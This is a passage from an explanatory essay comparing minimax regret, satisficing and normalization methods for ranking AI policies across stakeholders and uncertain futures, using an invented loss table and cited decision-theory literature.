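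Stakeholders could also misreport their losses, just as Savage feared that group members would misreport their probabilities. If G claimed a loss of 55 points instead of 35 from approval in future 1, approval's regret would rise to 50 and liability, which G prefers, would rank first.

Minimax regret can also recommend different choices when policies are considered together rather than separately. In another of Anderson and Zachary's examples, each of two projects costs 3 units in one scenario and avoids a cost of 4 in the other. Considered separately, each project is worth doing because the largest regret is 3 with it and 4 without it. When the planner considers them together, the largest regret is 8 for doing neither, 4 for doing one and 6 for doing both. A legislature that applied the rule to two such bills separately would pass both, but it would pass only one if it considered them together.

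### What the axioms require

Savage's 1954 axioms imply that a consistent person acts as if minimizing expected loss under some set of probabilities. A rule that uses no probabilities must therefore break at least one of these axioms. Anderson and Zachary prove that, when there are at least three options, any continuous rule that ranks them by their regrets and satisfies independence gives the same ranking as expected loss under some set of probabilities. An analyst who wants to use regret without probabilities has to accept that the ranking of two policies can change when other policies are added or removed.

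Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, studied the rules for choosing without probabilities by asking which axioms each one satisfies. Puppe and Schlag (2007), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, restate his axioms with some changes and prove that minimax regret is the only rule that meets all of these conditions:

- The rule ranks every pair of options on a given menu, without circles.
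- The names of the options and cases make no difference.
- An option that is better in every case ranks higher.
- Adding an exact copy of an existing case changes nothing.
- A background risk that is the same whichever option one chooses changes nothing.
- Adding an option that is not the sole best in any case changes nothing.
- Small changes in the figures do not cause sudden reversals.
- Choosing at random between two equally ranked options is no worse than choosing either.

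The proof also requires the ranges of possible outcomes in different cases to overlap, so that there is some basis for comparing them.

The sixth condition is a weaker form of independence. It guarantees that the slow, badly run approval scheme from the first section could not affect the ranking, because that scheme is not the best policy in any column. The Use ban can affect the ranking because it is the sole best policy in H1 and H2. Wald's rule satisfies full independence, which minimax regret does not, but it violates the condition about background risk. This is why a disaster that no policy could prevent changed the choice made by Wald's rule above.

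*Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences* (Stoye, 2011) brings several of these axiom systems into one framework and interprets violations of independence as a sign of ambiguity, meaning that the chooser has no definite probabilities. Someone who minimized expected loss under fixed probabilities would never reverse a choice between two options because a third became available.

A defender of the rule can also deny that the ban is irrelevant. Regret measures how much better off someone could have been, and that depends on which policies were available. Before the ban was on the list, H could complain in future 2 that approval was 20 points worse than the best policy. With the ban on the list, H can complain that it is 50 points worse. This defence is reasonable when a government could adopt the added policy. It is less convincing here, because H's larger complaint rests on a policy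 that would leave G with a regret of 85. The defence also gives no protection against proposals that someone adds only to shift the result.

One remedy is to fix in advance what policies are compared against. In *Risk management in multi-objective portfolio optimization under uncertainty*, Becker, Halffmann and Schöbel (2024) measure a portfolio's regret against chosen benchmarks, as investors commonly do, instead of against every possible portfolio. If the original four policies were the benchmarks, adding the ban would not change any other policy's regret, and approval would stay first. But someone has to choose the benchmarks, and two of the four methods Becker and colleagues tried produced benchmarks too extreme to be very useful in practice.

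Anderson and Zachary suggest comparing each option with the median option in each case, which is harder to manipulate with extreme figures. In the illustration, adding the ban still reverses the ranking of approval and liability. Without the ban, approval's largest shortfall from the median is 5 and liability's is 10, so approval ranks above liability. With the ban, approval's is 10 and liability's is 0, so liability ranks above approval.

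### When one extreme case decides

The rule uses very little of the table. All four scores in the original ranking come from C2 and G1, so deleting both of H's columns would not change any of them. Adding a thousand people who share H's view would not help H either. Savage called his group rule "flagrantly undemocratic" because an opinion's influence does not depend on how many people hold it.

Extreme scenarios also determine the result in real applications. In 2015 National Grid, which ran Britain's electricity system, used minimax regret to recommend how much generating capacity to secure for the winter of 2019–20. It had to weigh the risk of blackouts against the money wasted on excess capacity. The company examined 19 scenarios, but Anderson and Zachary show that the two most extreme alone determined its recommendation of 47.8 gigawatts. The other 17 could have changed without affecting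 it, as long as none became more extreme than those two. In 2021 a government-appointed panel raised concerns about how extreme the deciding scenarios were.

In the central calculation by DeCanio and colleagues, 37 of the 43 policies have their largest regret in the same case, which combines the lowest discount rate with the climate model that predicts the most warming. Planners who use minimax regret avoid arguing about probabilities, but they still have to argue about which extreme cases to include. In AI policy, they might argue over whether to include a future in which nobody can control advanced AI, or a stakeholder who counts every month of delay as a catastrophe.

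The rule also ignores how likely the largest regret is to occur. In the early 1950s, Savage imagined an even-money bet of five dollars that petrol engines in American cars would be obsolete by 1970. The largest regret is five dollars whether one takes the bet or refuses it, so the rule recommends tossing a coin, although almost anyone would have bet against obsolescence. Savage thought minimax rules could still be acceptable when even the largest regret was small, but by 1971 he had lost faith in them and listed them among the "ill-founded" devices of statistics.

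A softer version of the rule reduces the influence of extreme cases by ranking policies by the 90th percentile of their regrets. With 100 cases, this means ignoring roughly the ten worst for each policy, but six cases are too few for it to work well. With six, a common formula for the percentile takes the midpoint between the two largest regrets, which gives 27.5 for approval, 32.5 for liability, 45 for disclosure and 57.5 for the pause. The order stays the same. Dropping each policy's worst case puts liability first, with 20 against approval's 25. But the case dropped for liability is C2, where AI is hard to control and C fears catastrophe. Because the cases represent people as well as futures, ignoring the worst ones can mean ignoring someone's main concern.

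Another version ranks policies by average regret, which puts liability first with 13.3, followed by approval with 19.2, disclosure with 20.8 and the pause with 24.2. Adding the Use ban cannot change the order of these four, because it raises all their averages by the same amount. Average regret also always gives the same ranking as average loss, because the two differ by the same amount for every policy. It is ordinary cost-benefit analysis with equal weight on every case, so the choice of cases determines how much each future counts, as probabilities otherwise would. If an analyst split future 2 into two identical futures, the pause would overtake disclosure, with an average regret of 21.7 against 23.9, while the minimax ranking would stay the same.

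This equivalence also changes how to read the climate study. Rennels and colleagues report that the path with the smallest average regret reaches zero emissions in 2050, as does the minimax path. By their own formula, the path with the smallest average regret must also have the best average result across the 100 models. Averaging and minimax regret therefore give the same date when applied to the same 100 candidate paths. The path that reached zero nearly thirty years later was not among those candidates, because the researchers optimized it separately, so averaging alone cannot explain the delay.

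## How does satisficing rank policies, and who sets the thresholds?

Under satisficing, each stakeholder states the largest loss they will accept, and the analyst counts how often each policy stays within that limit. Minimax regret and average regret instead measure how far each policy falls short of the best one.

### Counting acceptable cases

Call stakeholder *k*'s threshold t_k. The domain criterion scores each policy by the share of cases (pairs of a stakeholder and a future) in which it meets the threshold:

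D(a) = (number of pairs (k, s) with L_k(a, s) ≤ t_k) ÷ (number of all pairs)

The policy that performs acceptably in the largest share of plausible futures ranks first. McPhail and colleagues describe the criterion as the volume of the space of plausible futures in which an option performs acceptably. Planners usually simplify this by sampling futures and counting those in which the option is acceptable. A related method, info-gap decision theory, measures how far conditions can depart from a best guess before an option fails its threshold.

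The table below shows how many of the six cases each policy passes when all three stakeholders set the same threshold.

| Policy (illustration only) | 20 | 30 | 40 | 45 | 50 | 65 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Liability for present harms | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Pause | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Disclosure | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

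With every threshold at 40, liability ranks first, passing five of the six cases, followed by the pause with four, and approval and disclosure with three each. With every threshold at 50, approval passes all six, liability five, and disclosure and the pause four each. Approval moves from joint last to first because three of its losses (45, 45 and 50) are above 40 but no higher than 50.

When all cases share one threshold, a policy passes every case once the threshold reaches that policy's largest loss. As the threshold rises, the first policy to pass every case is therefore the one whose largest loss is smallest, which is also the best policy under Wald's rule.

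McPhail and colleagues say that the choice of threshold sets the level of risk aversion, and that a very demanding threshold makes the metric very risk-averse. In the illustration, the stricter threshold has the opposite effect. At a threshold of 20, disclosure ranks first, even though C loses 80 points under it if AI is hard to control. At 50, approval ranks first, and no one ever loses more than 50 points under it. Most policies miss a strict threshold in the bad cases anyway, so the good cases decide the ranking. A looser threshold favors policies that avoid the worst outcomes.

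Satisficing compares each loss only with the threshold of the person who assigned it. If H doubled both H's threshold and every number in H's columns, the ranking would stay the same. Under minimax regret, the ranking could change, because that rule compares H's regrets directly with G's. But the domain criterion still treats a case that H finds unacceptable as equal to one that C finds unacceptable.

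### When every requirement must be met

*A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (Simon, 1955) describes a stricter version of satisficing. In its example, a house seller regards any price above $15,000 as satisfactory, so offers of $16,000 and $25,000 both qualify. A seller who had both offers at once would take the higher one, but sellers may have to accept or refuse each offer before the next arrives. Similarly, a chess player who finds a forced checkmate seldom looks for another.

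Simon extended the idea to results with several components, which could be the payoffs to different members of a group, the different values one person holds, or the possible consequences of one act. A result is satisfactory only if every component reaches its own required level. In the illustration, a policy must therefore pass all six cases. The next table gives the lowest threshold at which each stakeholder would find a policy acceptable in both futures.

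| Policy (illustration only) | C must accept | H must accept | G must accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | 45 | 50 | 35 |
| Liability for present harms | 65 | 30 | 30 |
| Pause | 20 | 40 | 80 |
| Disclosure | 80 | 60 | 20 |

If all three stakeholders refuse to accept a loss of more than 40, no policy satisfies everyone. Simon acknowledged that his rule does not guarantee a solution, and said that people may lower their aspirations when satisfactory options are hard to find, or look for new options. When he gave students and friends a problem in which one choice promised either a very large profit or ruin, they were extremely reluctant to stick to the permitted choices and tried to invent safer ones. In the illustration, negotiators could look for a version of approval that cut C's largest loss by 5 points and H's by 10. If G's losses stayed below 40, that version would satisfy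 everyone.

Lowering aspirations is less attractive when thresholds represent people's claims on a government. People who have learned to expect little may say they can live with a large loss, and they are then counted as satisfied.

A single stakeholder can also have several requirements. H might care separately about discrimination, fraud and lost work, each with its own measure and threshold. Such a list is an objective set. If *j* stands for one objective, stakeholder *k* is satisfied with policy *a* in future *s* only if

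L_kj(a, s) ≤ t_kj for every objective *j* in the set.

Adding an objective can lower the share of futures in which a policy meets every objective, but can't raise it. Suppose a policy meets each objective in 80% of futures, and success on one is unrelated to success on the others. With three objectives, it meets all of them in about 51% of futures; with six, 26%; and with ten, 11%. The drop is smaller when the policy tends to meet the objectives in the same futures, and larger when the objectives conflict. With two objectives, the policy could meet both in anywhere from 60% to 80% of futures.

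Applying a threshold to each objective, instead of to their average, can change which policy wins. Suppose H's losses in the illustration are averages of three objectives. Under approval, the losses for discrimination, fraud and lost work are 30, 35 and 70 in future 1, and 40, 40 and 70 in future 2. The averages are 45 and 50, as before, so approval passes both cases if H applies a threshold of 50 to the average. If H applies that threshold to each objective, approval fails both cases because the loss of 70 for lost work is too high. Approval then has four passes instead of six, and liability ranks first with its original five, provided that H's losses under liability are no more than 50 on any objective.

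### Near misses and extinction

The domain criterion doesn't account for how far a policy misses the threshold. At a threshold of 40, approval fails three cases by 5, 5 and 10 points, while liability fails one case by 25. If C's loss from liability in future 2 were 100 instead of 65, because everyone dies, liability would still pass five of six cases and rank first. Minimax regret would rank it last, with a regret of 80.

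An analyst can recover some of the lost information by setting more than one threshold. With a second threshold at 90 to mark disaster, each policy faces twelve tests. Liability, which now ends in extinction in future 2, and the pause each pass ten, while approval and disclosure each pass nine. The second threshold removes liability's lead but still lets five good cases make up for an extinction.

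Adding more thresholds brings the ranking closer to a ranking by average loss. If the analyst set a threshold at every whole number from 0 to 99, each extra point of loss would give a policy one fewer pass, and the two rankings would be the same.

A hard constraint is a stronger fix. The analyst rejects any policy that exceeds a set limit in any future, then counts passes among the rest. McPhail and colleagues consider satisficing metrics most suitable when a system has real limits of this kind, as with a city that must not run out of water or a project with a fixed budget. If no policy may impose a loss of more than 90 on C, the version of liability that leads to extinction is rejected, and the pause ranks first at a threshold of 40.

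But a constraint lets a stakeholder veto policies. With the original losses, if C refuses any loss above 40, only the pause is acceptable. If G also refuses any loss above 40, no policy is acceptable. If both accept losses up to 50, only approval is acceptable.

The choice of futures matters here too. The previous section added a future in which AI is so hard to control that C loses between 95 and 97 points under every policy. With that future included, a constraint at 90 would rule out every policy. The ordinary domain criterion would instead count that future as a failure for every policy, so C's unavoidable loss would not favour any of them.

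### Does counting futures bring probabilities back?

*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) examines the philosophical case for robust satisficing, which means choosing the option that gives acceptable results across the widest range of possibilities. The paper discusses uncertainty about facts and sets aside disagreement about values, so its arguments would have to be extended to apply to C, H and G.

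They start by objecting to relying on a best guess. The philosopher John Broome advises climate policymakers who lack firm probabilities to estimate them as well as they can and choose the policy with the best expected result. But that policy might be disastrous under other probabilities that the evidence does not rule out. Philosophers sometimes picture the sets of probabilities that fit the evidence as a committee in which each member is certain of one set. Following a best guess means obeying one member and ignoring the rest. Considering only the most pessimistic member has the same fault.

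Robust satisficing judges each policy across all the probabilities under consideration. Suppose policy X has a loss of 0 points if AI is easy to control and 60 if it is hard to control, while policy Y has a loss of 20 either way. If *p* is the probability that AI is hard to control, X has an expected loss of 60*p*, which is lower than Y's when *p* is below one third. Starr's original domain criterion gives equal weight to every value of *p* from 0 to 1 and picks the policy that is best over the largest share of them, which is Y, with two thirds. The satisficing version ranks policies by the share of values for which their expected loss is acceptable. With a threshold of 30, X is acceptable for half the values of *p* and Y for all of them, so Y ranks higher.

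Measuring these shares, however, seems to require the probabilities that deep uncertainty rules out. Someone who thinks every value of *p* is equally likely must also think that AI has a one-half chance of being hard to control, because one half is the average of those values. Savage had made the general point that probabilities about probabilities reduce to ordinary ones.

Mogensen and Thorstad offer a possible reply. If the evidence is too thin to support any exact probability, then no committee member is correct, and the members' weights are not their chances of being correct. Mogensen and Thorstad are unsure how persuasive this reply is. Planners often call the probabilities "unknown", which suggests that there is a right answer.

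The reply does not work when planners count futures directly, as they usually do, because exactly one future will come true. For a single stakeholder, the domain criterion gives the same ranking as an expected score in which every future is equally likely, an acceptable result scores 1 and an unacceptable one scores 0. In 1972, Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta noted this kind of equivalence for their robustness measure.

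As with average regret, splitting future 2 into two identical futures can therefore change the ranking. At a threshold of 50, disclosure and the pause tie with four passes each. After the split, the pause passes six of the nine cases and disclosure passes five.

The reply is more convincing for stakeholders. C, H and G are people with different concerns, and no one has to believe that exactly one of them has the true definition of harm. Giving their cases equal weight is therefore a decision about influence and needs no probabilities, but it still affects the result. At a threshold of 40, liability beats the pause by five passes to four. If two more people with C's losses and C's threshold join, the pause wins by eight passes to seven out of ten. Adding them would make no difference under minimax regret.

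### Why settle for good enough?

Even someone who accepts counting might prefer to count the cases in which a policy is best. Simon's reasons for satisficing do not settle this, because he was describing a search, in which stopping early saves effort. A table of policies already lists all the options, and Mogensen and Thorstad consider the comparison with Simon misleading.

The philosopher Michael Slote went further than Simon and argued that people may sometimes choose less than the best even when the better option has no added drawbacks. Robust satisficing does not depend on this claim. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest that being acceptable in as many cases as possible could be a requirement, with other considerations used to choose among the policies that meet it. At a threshold of 55, for example, both approval and the slow, badly run approval scheme from the first section pass all six cases.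 The analyst can then reject the slow scheme because the better-run one dominates it.

Their own argument for satisficing comes from voting theory. Suppose 60% of voters want to fight climate change with both a carbon tax and subsidies, and 40% want only a tax. Under plurality voting, where each person votes for one option, the combination wins. But if the ballot offers two versions of the combination and its supporters split equally, each version gets 30% and the tax wins. Under approval voting, each person votes for every option they find acceptable, so most supporters of one version would also vote for the other.

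Starr's criterion resembles plurality voting, with probabilities in place of voters, and robust satisficing resembles approval voting. The difference matters because analysts can split a policy into separate versions almost however they like. In the illustration, liability has the lowest loss in H1 and H2. If an analyst replaced it with two versions, one slightly better in H1 and the other in H2, each would be the best policy in only one case, but each would be acceptable in about as many cases as the original.

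This protection depends on fixed thresholds. Lempert and colleagues define a robust strategy as one with small regret, and regret depends on which policies are on the list. Suppose the stakeholders in the illustration accept any regret up to 30. Approval meets that threshold in six cases and liability in five. If someone adds the Use ban from the previous section, approval meets it in only four cases and ranks below liability, which still meets it in five. With fixed limits on loss, adding the ban would not change any other policy's count.

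Lempert and colleagues prefer to measure regret because decision makers want choices that will not look foolish in hindsight. Mogensen and Thorstad think it matters more that adding an option does not change which one wins. They also argue that a catastrophe is bad by a standard that does not depend on the available choices. If a runaway greenhouse effect made Earth uninhabitable, people would call it a catastrophe even if they learned that nobody could have stopped it.

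The voting argument supports satisficing over counting first-place rankings, but it does not show that satisficing is better than all alternatives. Many other voting methods don't require a line between acceptable and unacceptable options, and Mogensen and Thorstad see this as the strongest obstacle to their case.

### Setting the line

Under the domain criterion, stakeholders need only say which losses they can accept, not how much worse one loss is than another, but even setting a threshold can be hard. A threshold affects the ranking only if some policies meet it and others do not. If H thinks no amount of unlawful discrimination is acceptable and reports a threshold of 0, every policy in the illustration fails both of H's cases, and the ranking depends entirely on C and G. A very tolerant stakeholder also loses influence, because every policy passes.

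Stakeholders who understand this have a reason to misreport their thresholds. With all thresholds at 50, approval wins with six passes to liability's five. Suppose H can accept a loss of 50 but reports a threshold of 40. Approval now fails both of H's cases and falls to four passes, so liability wins with five, and H prefers liability to approval in both futures. Any report from 30 to just below 45 would have the same effect. Exaggerating further would backfire. If H reported 10, liability would fail H's cases too, and approval would win by four passes to three.

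Mogensen and Thorstad set strategic voting aside because the "voters" in their analysis are probabilities, but stakeholders are people and can act strategically. Their thresholds are also harder to check than their losses. An outsider can compare a claim about lost jobs with evidence from the labour market, but only H knows how much H would put up with.

H needs to know roughly how the policies score for everyone else to choose the most useful false threshold. Some planners show stakeholders the tradeoffs before asking for their minimum requirements, as in many-objective robust decision making. This helps honest participants give informed answers, but it also gives dishonest participants the information they need to misreport.

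If several stakeholders misreport their thresholds at once, the winning policy may not be the first choice of any of them. Suppose G, who likes disclosure most, reports a threshold of 20 to make approval and liability fail, while H reports 40 and C stays at 50. G has then helped the pause, the policy G likes least, to win with four passes, ahead of disclosure and liability with three each and approval with two.

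Trying many thresholds is one way to reduce the influence of any single report. Hadjimichael, Quinn and Wilson (2020), in *Defining robustness, vulnerabilities, and consequential scenarios for diverse stakeholder interests*, did this for hundreds of water users in the Colorado part of the Upper Colorado River Basin. They tested many definitions of acceptable performance by varying the size and frequency of the shortages that each user would tolerate. Robustness differed greatly between users. For the same user, both robustness and the conditions that caused trouble changed with the definition. Hadjimichael and colleagues therefore warn against combining users into broad groups.

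The same exercise can be done with the invented table. If each stakeholder's threshold can be 30, 40, 50 or 60, there are 64 combinations. Liability alone ranks first in 32 of them and ties for first in another 20. Approval alone ranks first in the remaining 12, where C and H both have thresholds of at least 50 and G has a threshold of at least 40. Approval's first place at a shared threshold of 50 therefore depends on all three stakeholders being fairly tolerant.

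Trying many thresholds shows this dependence, but someone still has to choose the range to try. If the four possible thresholds were 20, 30, 40 and 50, approval would win outright in only 2 of the 64 combinations. A stakeholder who could no longer gain much by misreporting a single threshold might argue over the range instead.

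## Can losses defined by different people be put on one scale?

Minimax regret has to compare one stakeholder's losses with another's, which the domain criterion avoids. In the illustration, approval's largest regret is 30 points, for G, and liability's is 45 points, for C. The rule ranks approval above liability because 30 is less than 45, which makes sense only if a point of G's loss is as bad as a point of C's. The table doesn't show that it is, because each stakeholder wrote down numbers between 0 and 100 and any of them could have used a different scale.

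### What a point is worth

If one of C's points should count for *k* of anyone else's, the analyst multiplies both of C's columns by *k*. This multiplies C's regrets by *k* and does not change H's or G's. The table gives each policy's largest regret for several values of *k*.

| Policy (illustration only) | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | 30 | 30 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
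| Liability for present harms | 22.5 | 45 | 90 | 135 | 180 |
| Disclosure | 30 | 60 | 120 | 180 | 240 |
| Pause | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |

As *k* rises from 1, approval stays first until *k* = 3, where it ties with the pause. Above 3, the pause ranks first, although it came last in the original ranking. C has no regret under the pause, so the pause's score stays at G's regret of 75 while the other three policies' scores keep growing. If *k* falls below two thirds, liability ranks first. Liability also overtakes approval if H's points count more than 1.8 times as much as everyone else's, or if G's count more than 1.5 times as much.

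The domain criterion avoids this problem as long as each threshold moves with its scale. The rescaling doesn't have to be a multiplication. Suppose all thresholds are 40 and C decides to report the square of every loss. C's losses of 80 and 45 become 6,400 and 2,025, and C's threshold becomes 1,600. The same losses are above the threshold as before, so every policy passes the same cases. Under minimax regret, the same change would put the pause first, because approval's regret in C2 would rise from 25 to 1,625.

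Stakeholders who want to use regret don't have to agree on an exact rate. In the illustration, approval stays first as long as nobody's point is worth more than 1.5 times anybody else's. The economist Amartya Sen argued more generally in *The Possibility of Social Choice* (1999) that social choice can use comparisons between people that aren't very precise, which he calls partial comparability. Partial comparability helps only when stakeholders' rates are fairly close. Someone who thinks extinction is thousands of times worse than a disaster that kills a million people is unlikely to accept a limit of 1.5.

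### Which comparisons each rule needs

In 1970, Sen worked out how to classify rules by the comparisons they require. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes three kinds. A level comparison determines whether one person is better off than another. A unit comparison measures how large one person's gain is relative to another's. A zero comparison determines only whether someone is above or below a fixed line. The following table applies this classification to losses.

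| Rule | Comparison between stakeholders | Rescaling that leaves the ranking alone |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | None | Any increasing rescaling, different for each stakeholder |
| Domain criterion | Which side of the threshold each loss is on | The same, if thresholds move too |
| Wald's rule | Levels | Any increasing rescaling, identical for all stakeholders |
| Minimax regret and average loss | Units | One multiplier for all; each stakeholder may add a different constant |

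Regret is a difference between two of the same person's losses, so adding 20 to every loss in H's columns doesn't change it. The addition would affect Wald's rule, because H's 60 would become 80. But applying Wald's rule only requires knowing which person's loss is worse, not by how much.

A rule that makes no comparisons between people is subject to the economist Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. With three or more options, no such rule can do all of the following: handle any set of preferences, rank every option consistently, follow a unanimous preference, rank each pair using only people's views of that pair, and avoid making one person a dictator. Sen showed that measuring the strength of each person's preferences doesn't help if their scales cannot be compared. Allowing any one of the three comparisons removes the impossibility. The zero comparison is the least demanding. The encyclopedia's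 example of a rule that uses it is a head count of the people below a line, as in simple poverty statistics. The domain criterion is also a head count. The encyclopedia calls head counts less compelling than the alternatives, and the previous section gave a reason, which is that a near miss counts as much as extinction.

### Giving everyone the same range

If nobody knows the right rate for converting one person's losses into another's, an analyst can choose one by a formula. The best-known formula comes from relative utilitarianism, which Dhillon and Mertens derive from weakened versions of Arrow's conditions in *Relative Utilitarianism* (1999). The formula rescales each person's utility, a measure of how much they favour an outcome, so that their worst outcome scores 0 and their best scores 1, and then adds the results.

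The rescaled numbers can be read as probabilities in a gamble. C's losses in the table run from 5 to 80, and approval gives C a loss of 45 in future 2, which is 53% of the way from C's best outcome to C's worst. If C's numbers follow expected utility theory, C is indifferent between that outcome and a gamble with a 53% chance of the worst outcome and a 47% chance of the best.

The same rescaling works for regret and only requires dividing each stakeholder's regrets by the range of that stakeholder's losses. The ranges in the original table are 75 for C, 40 for H and 75 for G.

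| Policy (illustration only) | C | H | G | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability for present harms | 0.60 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| Approval before release | 0.33 | 0.625 | 0.40 | 0.625 |
| Disclosure | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Pause | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Liability now narrowly beats approval. Dividing by 40 instead of 75 makes each of H's points count as much as 1.875 of the others', just over the 1.8 at which the order changes. Adding the rescaled losses, as Dhillon and Mertens do, also favours liability. It has the lowest total in both futures, so it would win whatever the probabilities, though its lead over the pause in future 2 is small (1.38 against 1.43). When people also disagree about the probabilities, *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (Brandl, 2020) averages their beliefs before adding up their rescaled utilities.

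The formula is attractive because a stakeholder gains nothing by choosing larger units. If C multiplied every loss by a thousand, the table above would not change. A stakeholder can still gain by exaggerating a single loss.

Its main weakness is that the range depends on which policies are listed. Suppose someone proposes voluntary disclosure, under which developers publish only what they choose, with invented losses of 10, 80, 55, 65, 5 and 20. Disclosure dominates this policy, because C and G lose the same under both and H loses more under the voluntary version. Although no one would adopt the voluntary version, adding it to the list raises H's highest loss from 60 to 65 and H's range from 40 to 45, so approval's score falls to 0.56 and approval beats liability again. Plain minimax regret is at least unaffected by dominated policies. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) criticizes relative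 utilitarianism for this dependence on the list and traces the criticism to Arrow.

The alternative is to measure the range over every possible outcome, including those not on the list. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, set out both versions and prove that each is the only rule satisfying its own set of conditions. They borrow an example to show why outcomes outside the list might matter. A planner is choosing for five kindergarten children. Under option *x*, four of them get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of a painful illness. Under option *y*, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. If the range covers only *x* and *y*, every child's preference has the same strength, and *x* wins by four to one. If the range also covers outcomes in which each of the other children dies, the extra toy becomes a tiny part of their range, and *y*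 wins.

The wider range suits the children because the same terrible outcome is possible for all of them. Stakeholders in AI policy have different ideas of the worst that could happen, and the method can perversely reduce a stakeholder's influence because they have thought of worse outcomes than the policies being ranked could cause. Suppose C can imagine outcomes far worse than any in the table, so that C's full range is 750 points, while H's and G's ranges stay the same. C's largest regret from liability then shrinks from 0.60 to 0.06, and liability wins easily with a score of 0.27.

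### Giving everyone the same spread

A range depends only on the two most extreme entries. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord argue for equalizing the variance instead of the range. Variance measures how widely all the entries are spread around their average. They mainly discuss moral uncertainty, where one person is unsure which ethical theory is right and the theories have no common unit. They treat this as formally the same problem as making comparisons between people.

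Their argument against equal ranges concerns Sophie, who is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism and gives a 1% chance to a theory that forbids lying absolutely. On the utilitarian theory, the worst possible outcome is ten billion lives of agony. Sophie could save her family by lying to a murderer at the door. Under equal ranges, the lie is as bad on the absolutist theory as those ten billion lives are on the utilitarian one, so she must tell the truth even though she gives the absolutist theory only a 1% chance. Almost every choice puts the full range at stake for a theory that sorts everything into two categories, which seldom happens for a theory with many gradations.

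Similarly, in AI policy, one stakeholder may see only rights violated and rights respected, while another sees many degrees of harm. Given ten outcomes, the first might assign a loss of 0 to five and 100 to the other five, while the second assigns 0 to one, 100 to another and 50 to the remaining eight. Both ranges are 100, but the standard deviations (the square roots of the variances) are 50 and about 22. Equalizing the variances would make each of the second stakeholder's points count for about 2.2 of the first's.

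In the illustration, the standard deviations are 27.6 for C, 11.7 for H and 22.0 for G. Dividing the regrets by these gives 1.63 for liability, 2.14 for approval, 2.56 for disclosure and 3.40 for the pause. Liability's lead is larger than with equal ranges, and adding voluntary disclosure doesn't reverse it.

A problem with variance is that it depends on how many similar options are on the list. Adding two exact copies of liability would change every standard deviation, though it would not change any range. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues accept that their method needs a weighting over all possible options, and they suggest using the probabilities that a decision-maker would give to facing each option before having any evidence. A group that cannot agree on probabilities would find it hard to agree on this weighting.

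They defend variance by a principle of "equal say". A theory that rates all options the same has no influence on a choice, so they measure a theory's say by its distance from such a theory. If distance means straight-line distance, giving all theories an equal say means giving them the same variance. Other measures of distance lead to giving them the same range, or the same average gap between each option and the median one. A second argument, based on voting power, also favours variance under the assumptions they find most natural. They call their conclusion tentative.

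Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also prefer to normalize across all the decisions someone might face. Normalizing within each decision can produce cycles, where X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X. It also treats every decision as equally important to everyone, even though a choice about whether to lie may matter little to a utilitarian and a great deal to a follower of Kant, and a law on hiring software may matter far more to H than to C. But they admit that normalizing across all decisions is much harder in practice.

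### Why equal ranges are a moral claim

H's losses in the table span 40 points and C's span 75. H may give milder numbers to equally serious losses, or the choice among these four policies may matter less to H. Equalizing the ranges is right in the first case but erases a real difference in the second, and the numbers alone are not enough to tell which case applies.

Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, derive relative utilitarianism from a condition of impartiality. Under this condition, society should be indifferent when two people have opposite preferences of equal strength and nobody else cares. To decide when two preferences are equally strong, they measure strength on the scale from 0 to 1. They call this choice a normative judgment and say that it treats people as having the same capacity for well-being "even if they do not". They follow the economist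 Lionel Robbins, who wrote in 1938 that the assumption of equal capacity rests on "ethical principle rather than scientific demonstration".

There is a good ethical case for the principle when each person speaks for their own life, because without it someone with unusually intense preferences could control every decision. An objection in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that some people have expensive tastes. If one person's best outcome is plain food and another's is caviar, equal ranges treat the two meals as equally good for the people who eat them.

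The case for equal ranges is weaker for C, H and G, who mostly speak about harm to others. H may represent millions of job applicants, and C everyone who would die in a catastrophe. Giving H and C an equal say is fair to the two of them, but it may not be fair to the people they are worried about. If one danger threatens a thousand times as many people as another, equal ranges erase the difference. But if the analyst keeps the difference, C can win every argument by describing a larger disaster. The analyst therefore has to trade fairness between advocates against fairness between victims, and no calculation can determine the right balance.

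### Exchange rates between deaths and dollars

Another approach is to find something that all the stakeholders value and measure their losses in it. Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, define utilities as comparable precisely when they share such a unit. If C would spend $3 billion of public money to avoid one point of C's loss, and H and G would each spend $1 billion to avoid one of theirs, *k* would be 3, and approval would tie with the pause. The choice of unit still matters, because someone who sees little value in other public spending would offer more of it to avoid any loss, and so would gain influence. In his lecture, Sen raises the prior question, "interpersonal comparison of what?", and suggests that resources, or what people are able to do and be, may be better measures than pleasure or desire.

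Some documents seem to contain exchange rates between victims and money, because they pair a number of victims with a sum of money. The figures below come from the severity rubric in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* and from California's SB 53, whose enacted text AGORA archives. The earlier figure for SB 53 comes from an analysis by the California State Assembly. The last column shows the sum of money divided by the number of victims.

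| Paired thresholds | Money | People | Implied rate per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi rubric, start of level 5 | $100 billion | 1 million deaths | $100,000 |
| Delphi rubric, top of level 4 | $10 billion | 1 million deaths | $10,000 |
| Delphi rubric, top of level 3 | $100 million | 99 casualties | About $1 million |
| SB 53, earlier version | $1 billion | 100 killed or seriously injured | $10 million |
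| SB 53, as enacted | $1 billion | 50 killed or seriously injured | $20 million |

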